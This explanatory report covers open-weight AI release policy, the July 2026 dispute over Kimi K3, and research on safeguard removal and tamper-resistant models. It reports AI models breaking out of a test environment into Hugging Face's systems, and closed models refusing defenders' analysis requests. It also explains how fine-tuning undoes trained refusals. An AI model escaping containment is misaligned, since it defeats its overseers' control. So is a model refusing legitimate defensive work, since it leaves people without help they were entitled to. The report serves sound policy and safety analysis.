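# Open Release of Capable AI Models: Restricting Modification or Strengthening Social and Legal Frameworks

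## Open-weight models, how they are changed, and two ways to respond

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to users. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and users reach it only through a service such as a chatbot. The difference matters for safety because anyone who has the weights can change how the model behaves and alter its safeguards, which are meant to stop it from helping with harm.

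One broad response is to restrict modification, for example by making models harder to alter or by withholding the weights. The other is to leave models modifiable and rely on laws, institutions and defences that limit harm whichever model a person uses. A public dispute over which approach deserves more emphasis began in July 2026.

### What an open release contains

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that same month, is a recent example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which are for practical purposes its weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot also published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. It did not release the training data, and the chip maker NVIDIA,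 which also offers the model, lists the data's size and collection method as undisclosed. Outsiders can therefore run and alter Kimi K3 but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

A model released with only its weights is better called "open-weight" than "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a matching definition for AI. Under this definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the parameters, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The raw data may stay private where the law prevents sharing, as with medical records. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers tested the definition on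 existing models and found that Pythia, OLMo and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral did not.

Weights-only release is more common than fuller release. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 language model releases, classed 27 as open weights and 14 as open source or reproducible. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a fuller release that includes intermediate versions of the model, all the training code and all the training data, but people must agree to a use policy before downloading the final models.

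Closed models also vary in how much access they give outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, sets out a scale that starts with models no outsider can use, followed by chat applications, programming interfaces, and services that let customers train a model further without holding its weights. Providers of these training services can still see how customers are modifying the model and stop them.

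### How people change a model

The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training on new data. A modifier collects examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions in a regional language with good answers. A program runs an example through the model and measures how far the output is from the desired answer. It then calculates a small change to each weight that would narrow the gap, makes those changes, and moves on to the next example. At the end, the modifier saves the new weights.

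Further training takes far less data than the original training. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab writes in *LoRA Without Regret* that leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words), whereas later rounds of training use much smaller and narrower datasets. It adds that adjusting a terabit of weights to store the information in a megabit or a gigabit of new data seems wasteful.

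Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that waste. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs in order to learn a new task has a simple structure, and that two small tables of numbers could therefore express it. A model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. B starts out as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before, and training then fills in the difference. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the sums are:

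- full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers to train
- the adapter: (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 numbers to train

The adapter is 128 times smaller. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used an even lower rank and adapted only some of the matrices. The file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

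The saving in computation is smaller, since every example must still pass through the whole frozen model. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation, according to Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret*. So a very large model is still expensive to change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that for the largest open models, the risk of malicious modification comes mainly from well-resourced actors. It also notes that one such actor is enough, because a modified model can be shared like any other file.

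Merging is the third technique. In the narrow sense, it means adding BA into W₀, which produces an ordinary set of weights that runs as fast as the original. More broadly, it means combining several fine-tuned models into one, most simply by averaging their corresponding weights. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports uses such as transferring skills between languages with a fraction of the compute needed for full retraining. It also lists dual-use risks among the field's pressing concerns.

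### How safeguards come off

A closed service usually has two kinds of safeguards. Some are in the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Others are separate software, such as filters that check inputs and outputs. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave out the separate software.

The trained refusals are harder to remove, but they are stored in the same adjustable numbers as everything else the model has learned. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If so, technical defences can only raise the effort needed to undo them. The researchers also count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

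Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Studies reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that this can happen even when the training data is ordinary and harmless. One proposed explanation is that safety training alters a model only superficially, so later training easily disturbs its effects. A hospital that adapts a model to its own notes could make it less safe without knowing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that standard tests often miss the change. Closed models that customers can fine-tune have the same weakness, but their provider has a chance to notice it.

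### What the developer gives up

A developer who publishes a model's weights loses three kinds of control, the first of which is monitoring. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where an open model may run: a user's own machine, a general cloud service, and a dedicated host that serves particular models to customers. By default, the developer can't see how the model is used in any of them. Dedicated hosts know which models they serve, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but this would not cover people who run the model on their own machines.

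Once a model is released, its developer also can't ensure that every copy is patched, because nobody has to install a corrected version. A gated download, like that of Apertus 1.5, at least lets the developer send updates to the people who registered.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, but went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped offering that model, but could not have withdrawn the existing copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that removing a model from the main hosting sites does hinder casual users, but a determined person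 can find a copy elsewhere. Since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release, there is good reason to be cautious about the timing of a release, even if one favours openness in general.

### What the ability to modify is good for

Much of the case for open weights depends on the same freedom to change the model. Research is the clearest example. Some work on how models function internally needs direct access to the weights. Others can also repeat an experiment on a published model because it stays available, whereas companies regularly retire their closed models. Safeguards can themselves obstruct research. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour online, including toxic speech. A rule against removing safeguards would have applied to these researchers too.

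Modifiers can adapt a model to languages and professions that its developer had no commercial reason to serve. They can run it on their own premises, which matters to hospitals and banks that cannot send confidential data to an outside company. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that an open model is a dependable base for its users because no provider can change or discontinue it. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims for themselves, and test a model with the same tools an attacker would have.

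Open weights help smaller firms compete by sparing them the cost of training a model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices (3.3 million hours of computing at $1.80 an hour), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost for leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Open weights also give more people the power to decide what a model may say, which otherwise belongs to a few companies.

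These benefits have limits. Researchers cannot trace a bias back to the training data from the weights alone, and cheap access to models does not make the chip market less concentrated. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models, so they inferred it from research on open-source software and open science.

### The two responses

A restriction on modification is any technical, contractual or legal measure that prevents or limits changes to a model. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, or train a model so that harmful fine-tuning takes more effort. They can attach a licence that forbids certain uses. They can also give selected users access first and publish the weights later, or never publish them. Governments can try to require any of these measures.

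A social and legal framework is the set of laws, institutions and defences that limit harm regardless of which model someone uses or how they changed it. Criminal law can punish the harmful act itself, such as making a sexual deepfake of a real person. Other laws can require websites to remove such material. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request. Ordering DNA is an example of a chokepoint, a step that many harmful uses must pass through and that someone can control. Defenders can also fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

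Some measures fall between the two responses. Legal duties on modifiers, such as testing a model after changing it, leave the model open but make changing it more burdensome, and they depend on courts or regulators to enforce them. Similarly, a hosting site may have a rule against models altered for harmful purposes. Deleting them doesn't stop anyone from altering a model, but it makes the results harder to find.

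The two responses can be combined. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, describe layers of safeguards in which a later layer may catch what an earlier one missed, with societal resilience as the last layer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for work on both safer open models and resilience, on the ground that open models will spread widely in any case. But the evidence for both responses is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world performance of tamper-resistant models as a key gap, and finds little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-related harms.

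### Marginal risk

Judging either response requires a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues propose marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what closed models and older technologies already make possible. Their method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add risk, estimates how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete.

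*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* assesses the marginal risk of open models in two cases. It rates the risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. It rates the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but a fine-tuned open model can depict a specific person, needs little skill to use and may run on a laptop. The low rating for software flaws dates from early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep the better tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents that find previously unknown flaws, so that case needs a fresh assessment.

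Marginal risk is the right baseline because a decision about a release can only affect the risk that the release adds. If dangerous information is already in a library, withholding a model that repeats it achieves little. Restrictions should likewise be judged by how much harm they prevent, given the models people have already downloaded. Marginal risk also depends on defences, so a model that adds serious risk in one country may add less in a better-prepared one.

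It is difficult to choose what to compare a new model with. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety policies allow them to relax their protections once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Each release may then look harmless next to the one before, but if ten successive releases each raised some risk by 5%, that risk would end up about 63% higher (1.05 to the tenth power is 1.63). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available, and recommends that they specify which. Both comparisons are useful, since comparing with available models shows what one more release would change, while comparing with a world without modern AI shows how much the risk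 has changed in total.

Kapoor and colleagues do not offer marginal risk as a complete rule for deciding on releases. It leaves out benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

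## The July 2026 dispute over open-weight models

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, scored it about three points behind the strongest closed model. Anyone with enough hardware could then run and alter a Chinese model close to the best American ones.

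Some American officials wanted to keep such models out of the country. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that parts of the administration had sought de facto bans a year earlier and that Kimi K3 had revived the idea. Two days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling a model made by the American company Anthropic. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Moonshot had already denied the charge, and several researchers doubted that Anthropic's model had been public long enough for Moonshot to have distilled it.

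In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. People on both sides of the dispute later cited the incident as evidence.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including NVIDIA and Meta, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google soon signed too, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July.

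The government did not impose the ban. The White House's August framework for reviewing new models did not restrict open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade restriction list either.

### Who stood to gain

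NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, so it profits when more organisations run their own. Forlini (2026) adds in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on NVIDIA's chips, which makes other customers more important to NVIDIA. Meta and Mistral publish open models themselves. Replit, a signatory that builds products on other companies' models, told Forlini that it would welcome the pressure on prices.

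Anthropic sells access to its models and has released none of them openly. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by August the company's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion and it was preparing to go public. Cheap open models threaten that business. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted rules its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

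OpenAI's interests are less clear. It also sells mostly closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that it and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But within days OpenAI had signed the letter. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared that the government would decide which models companies may offer. In June, the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

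Nearly everyone in the dispute argued for a policy that suited their business. This is a reason to check their claims, but it does not help much in choosing between them.

### The case in the letter

The signatories argue on economic grounds that open models widen access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Amodei agrees with most of this but disagrees with the signatories about security.

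The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models, they say, let many more people look for weaknesses and repair them. They want protections against demonstrated harms and oppose "premature restrictions".

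The Hugging Face incident gives this argument some support. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, which refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that it worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng calls this a clear example of open models making defence easier.

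The Hugging Face case does show the value of a model that no provider can switch off. But the attackers were capable models with reduced safeguards, and a modified open model could one day carry out a similar attack. Uren expects open models to reach this level of hacking before long, citing an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trail the best closed models by four to seven months. However, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government evaluators found Kimi K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other leading models. Closed providers could also have helped Hugging Face by giving verified defenders a version that refuses fewer requests.

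The letter says little about alternatives to restriction. Apart from shared tools for evaluating models, the policies it requests would mainly help people build and use AI. None would, for example, pay for better security at a hospital or power company.

### Amodei's reply

In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights.

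He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk, because developers give up so much control over them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce the risk, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

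Amodei proposes three other measures:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against distillation on an industrial scale
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release

The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wants the tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous.

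He rejects two of the signatories' claims, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He considers the opposite at least as likely. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. A software company can send users a fix over the internet, but a vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured before millions of people can receive it.

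Techdirt (2026) objects that Amodei offers little evidence for treating AI differently from earlier open technologies. Some indirect evidence comes from a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), that model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models came within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. The gpt-oss-120b score suggests that much of the relevant knowledge is already in models people can download, which supports Amodei's concern but weakens the case for withholding the next model. It does not show that a novice could use that knowledge to make a weapon.

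Amodei's statement does not say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. *Did Anthropic Ask for This?* quotes an earlier essay in which he wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks. That power would make mandatory testing a restriction on release. Amodei and the signatories both oppose banning open-weight models as a category, but they differ on whether a government should be able to stop a particular model before any harm has occurred.

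Techdirt argues that the proposal's compulsory testing could turn into paperwork that only the largest companies can afford. It also questions whether a crackdown on distillation would add to safety, since tests would catch a dangerous ability however the model had acquired it. That is a fair point about misuse, but Amodei wants the crackdown mainly because he fears authoritarian states.

Sacks predicted long queues at "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licences) and said China would not accept the same constraints. Kahn answered that restaurants and carmakers compete despite safety rules. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to design its proposals to slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones.

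The objection about China is the most serious, and Amodei partly concedes it. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes China will cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. Without its cooperation, one capable developer outside the system could still publish a model that others had held back.

### Nonproliferation and resilience

The case for limiting release predates this dispute. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that the risks of publishing some highly capable models could outweigh the benefits, and looked for other ways to obtain those benefits. Tse and colleagues want a wider margin of safety for open models than for closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that British and American government bodies recognise withholding the weights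 of the most advanced models as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear procedure exists for deciding when to withhold them.

Critics call this approach nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They made it their main answer to catastrophic risks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and defended it in a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. (Kapoor also led the work on marginal risk.)

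They argue that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls have been enormously expensive, but they work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, its main techniques are well known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that tried to stop AI from spreading would therefore have to keep extending its controls, from chips to open weights and perhaps to what researchers may publish. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could then defeat them all, and a society that had relied on those controls would have few other defences.

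Kapoor and Narayanan take their main example of resilience from computer security. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved their software, repaired flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them. Programs that search for flaws automatically have long outperformed unaided humans, and anyone can download them. These programs became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. But the change was painful, and for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and they accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

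They also explain why governments have done so little. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, companies and local institutions to act together, which the United States does badly, while a restriction may need only one decision by the executive. This weakens their position more than they acknowledge, because if a government is bad at ordinary policymaking, rejecting a restriction may leave people with no protection. A fair comparison is between restrictions that only partly work and defences that arrive late and underfunded.

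*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar idea as a complement to restrictions. It draws a comparison with climate policy, in which countries both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. One reason it gives is that as training costs fall, a rule about a fixed level of ability applies to more and more small developers. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

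Bernardi and colleagues describe how harm from AI comes about in five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions apply to the first two steps. Adaptation applies to the other three, and the researchers illustrate it with a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff:

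- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance by hiding staff contact details or punishing offenders.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files.
- Remedy reduces the damage after a success, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones so that the thief cannot rely on what he steals.

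Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, goes further, arguing that restricting open models can make matters worse. If people lose access to these models and have no supervised alternative, he expects them to turn to informal channels or to providers in countries with weaker rules, where authorities have less oversight. He would keep weights available and build checks into the chips that run them.

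Gomes draws his evidence from related fields. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that staff were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Both cases show that people get around restrictions, but not that total harm rose. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot also differs from an attacker, who would have avoided supervision in any case. For attackers, the more important displacement is from a withheld model to another of similar ability.

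### A simple model of harm

The last three steps that Bernardi and colleagues describe suggest a formula:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Avoidance reduces the number of attempted attacks, defence reduces their chance of success, and remedy reduces the damage. Restricting a model also reduces attempts, but only those that depend on that model. A social and legal framework has no effect until it is in operation, but then it affects every attacker.

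Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm. That is 20 successes and $20 million of harm a year, or $60 million over three years.

Now suppose a developer withholds a model on which 300 of those attempts depend. Four in five of the attackers give up, and the rest switch to another tool. The resulting drop of 240 attempts prevents $4.8 million of harm a year (240 × 2% × $1 million). After six months another developer publishes a comparable model and the effect ends, so the restriction prevents $2.4 million in total.

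Suppose instead that a framework cuts attempts by 10%, the chance of success by 20% and the damage by 15%. Yearly harm falls to $12.24 million (900 × 1.6% × $850,000), a saving of $7.76 million. The framework takes a year to set up, so it prevents about $15.5 million in harm over the three years.

The framework wins easily on these assumptions, but other assumptions reverse the result:

| Assumptions | Harm the restriction prevents | Harm the framework prevents |
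|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.4 million | $15.5 million |
| No comparable open model appears for three years | $14.4 million | $15.5 million |
| The same, and 600 attempts depend on the model | $28.8 million | $15.5 million |
| No comparable open model for three years, and the framework takes two years to set up | $14.4 million | $7.8 million |
| A comparable model appears after six months, but all 1,000 attempts depend on the model, and the framework takes two years and is half as effective | $8.0 million | $3.9 million |

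The value of withholding a model depends heavily on how soon a comparable one appears. The AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, which suggests that withholding a leading closed model delays access by less than a year. The delay could be longer if all the leading open developers also held back. This is possible, since Uren mentions reports that Beijing is considering export limits on open-weight models.

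The size of the damage does not by itself favour either response. If each successful attack cost $1 billion, every figure in the table would be a thousand times larger and the ranking would stay the same. Amodei's argument about biology depends on the assumptions in the last row, where attackers need the model and defences are slow and weak. Kapoor and Narayanan dispute both assumptions. They point out that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on these now, for example by screening DNA orders more carefully.

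A restriction can also take a useful tool away from defenders. In the example, 760 attempts a year remain after the developer withholds the model. If weaker defences raised the chance of success from 2% to just over 2.6%, those 760 attempts would do as much harm as the original 1,000. Any larger rise would mean the restriction did more harm than good. The signatories' argument implies that the effect on defenders is large, while Amodei doubts it, and the single incident at Hugging Face is not enough evidence to show who is right.

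The formula also shows why both sides could oppose a ban on use by American businesses. Such a ban would stop almost none of the 300 attempts, while legitimate users, including defenders, would lose access to the model. The formula is not enough on its own to choose a policy, because it leaves out the other benefits of openness and the cost of the framework.

A developer and a government could also use both responses. If the restriction lasted all three years and the framework began after one, together they would prevent about $26.2 million of harm. That is less than the sum of their separate effects, because the framework would have fewer attempts to act on. A six-month restriction would directly prevent $2.4 million of harm, and would prevent another $3.9 million if defenders used the withheld model during that time to get the framework running six months sooner.

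## Models built to resist modification

Instead of withholding a model, a developer worried about misuse can publish one that is hard to make dangerous. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to make a model harmful by changing its weights. Researchers have tried to increase it by training models against simulated attacks, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and by confining dangerous knowledge to parts of the model that the developer removes before release.

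A simpler method, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training a finished model rarely changes its internal knowledge deeply enough to prevent recovery.

### Training against simulated attacks

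Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make such safeguards last by rehearsing the attack during training. Their method, TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats a cycle:

1. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how well the altered copy handles hazardous text.
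3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping the model's performance on ordinary text.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise:

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The first half of the formula concerns harm. D_TR is a collection of hazardous text, and attack(θ) is the set of weights that a simulated attack produces. The penalty L_TR is high when the attacked model still does well on that text. E means the average over many simulated attacks.

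The second half protects ordinary performance. D_retain is a collection of ordinary text, and L_retain adds two penalties for each passage x:

L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

L_LM is the usual measure of the model's error in predicting the next word. The other term measures how far the model's internal signals, h, have moved from those of θ₀, the model before this training. The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness. Tamirisa and colleagues weighted safety three or four times as heavily as usefulness when they restricted hazardous knowledge.

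The results depended on the choice of L_TR. When it was designed to make the attacked model's prediction error as large as possible, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of a simulated attack, but the attacker soon recovered. The researchers did better by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model would spread its guesses about the next word as evenly as possible. After enough cycles, the simulated attacks failed from beginning to end.

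"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, using up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. It measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Random guessing scores 25%. It measured ordinary knowledge with a general exam that excluded subjects related to the hazardous knowledge.

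| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, no defence | Hazardous knowledge, TAR after attacks | Ordinary knowledge, no defence | Ordinary knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The best competing method for biosecurity ended at 61.3% after the attacks, so TAR was a large improvement. But TAR lowered the model's scores on ordinary knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and some attacks unlike those used in its training still worked. TAR did less to protect refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original model.

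Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) later tested several defences of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and warned against relying on them too heavily in their current state. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison, partly because two earlier evaluations had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models of up to about 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing, they searched for the version of the attack that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general test by more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 after tampering, including five with added defences.

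TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model's general test score was only 18%, compared with about 45% without the defence. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied them to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter.

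*TamperBench* measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, whereas TAR's best results in 2024 were on hazardous knowledge, so their results are not directly comparable. Even so, a defence's published figures warrant caution. Hossain and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure because people who run a model themselves may be able to get around its safeguards without changing the weights.

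### Leaving dangerous material out

O'Brien and colleagues intervened earlier, by filtering the training data. If a model never learns something, an attacker has to teach it that information and can't just recover it. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they removed text related to biological threats from the training data.

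The filter first searched every document for terms on a list. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The strictest version of the filter deleted all the others, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version sent some of these to a small AI classifier and kept the ones it classified as harmless. In the final phase of training, this cut the share of deleted documents from 9.36% to 4.96%.

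The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Filtering withstood this more than ten times as well as the best defences applied after training. The filtered models also still lacked knowledge of these threats after fine-tuning on harmless text, which quickly undid the other defences.

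The filtering classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, though the filters removed many harmless documents and standard tests could miss some effects. A larger drawback is that the developer has to commit to a filter early. Casper and colleagues point out that a mistake in the filter may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and the developer may then have to start again.

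Filtering has a clear weakness because a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 questions they wrote about biology papers, with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The models did well when they had the summary. Filtering removes particular facts but leaves the general abilities that make a model useful, such as reading a passage and reasoning about it. A model connected to a search engine could find some of the missing facts by itself.

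The researchers added a second defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. This made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood the strongest attack. They also say the marginal risk is smaller when dangerous information is easy to find by searching. That is less reassuring for more capable models, which might be able to combine and apply papers that a novice could find but not understand.

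### Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but would have to pay for another full training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project of AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a way to get both versions from one run.

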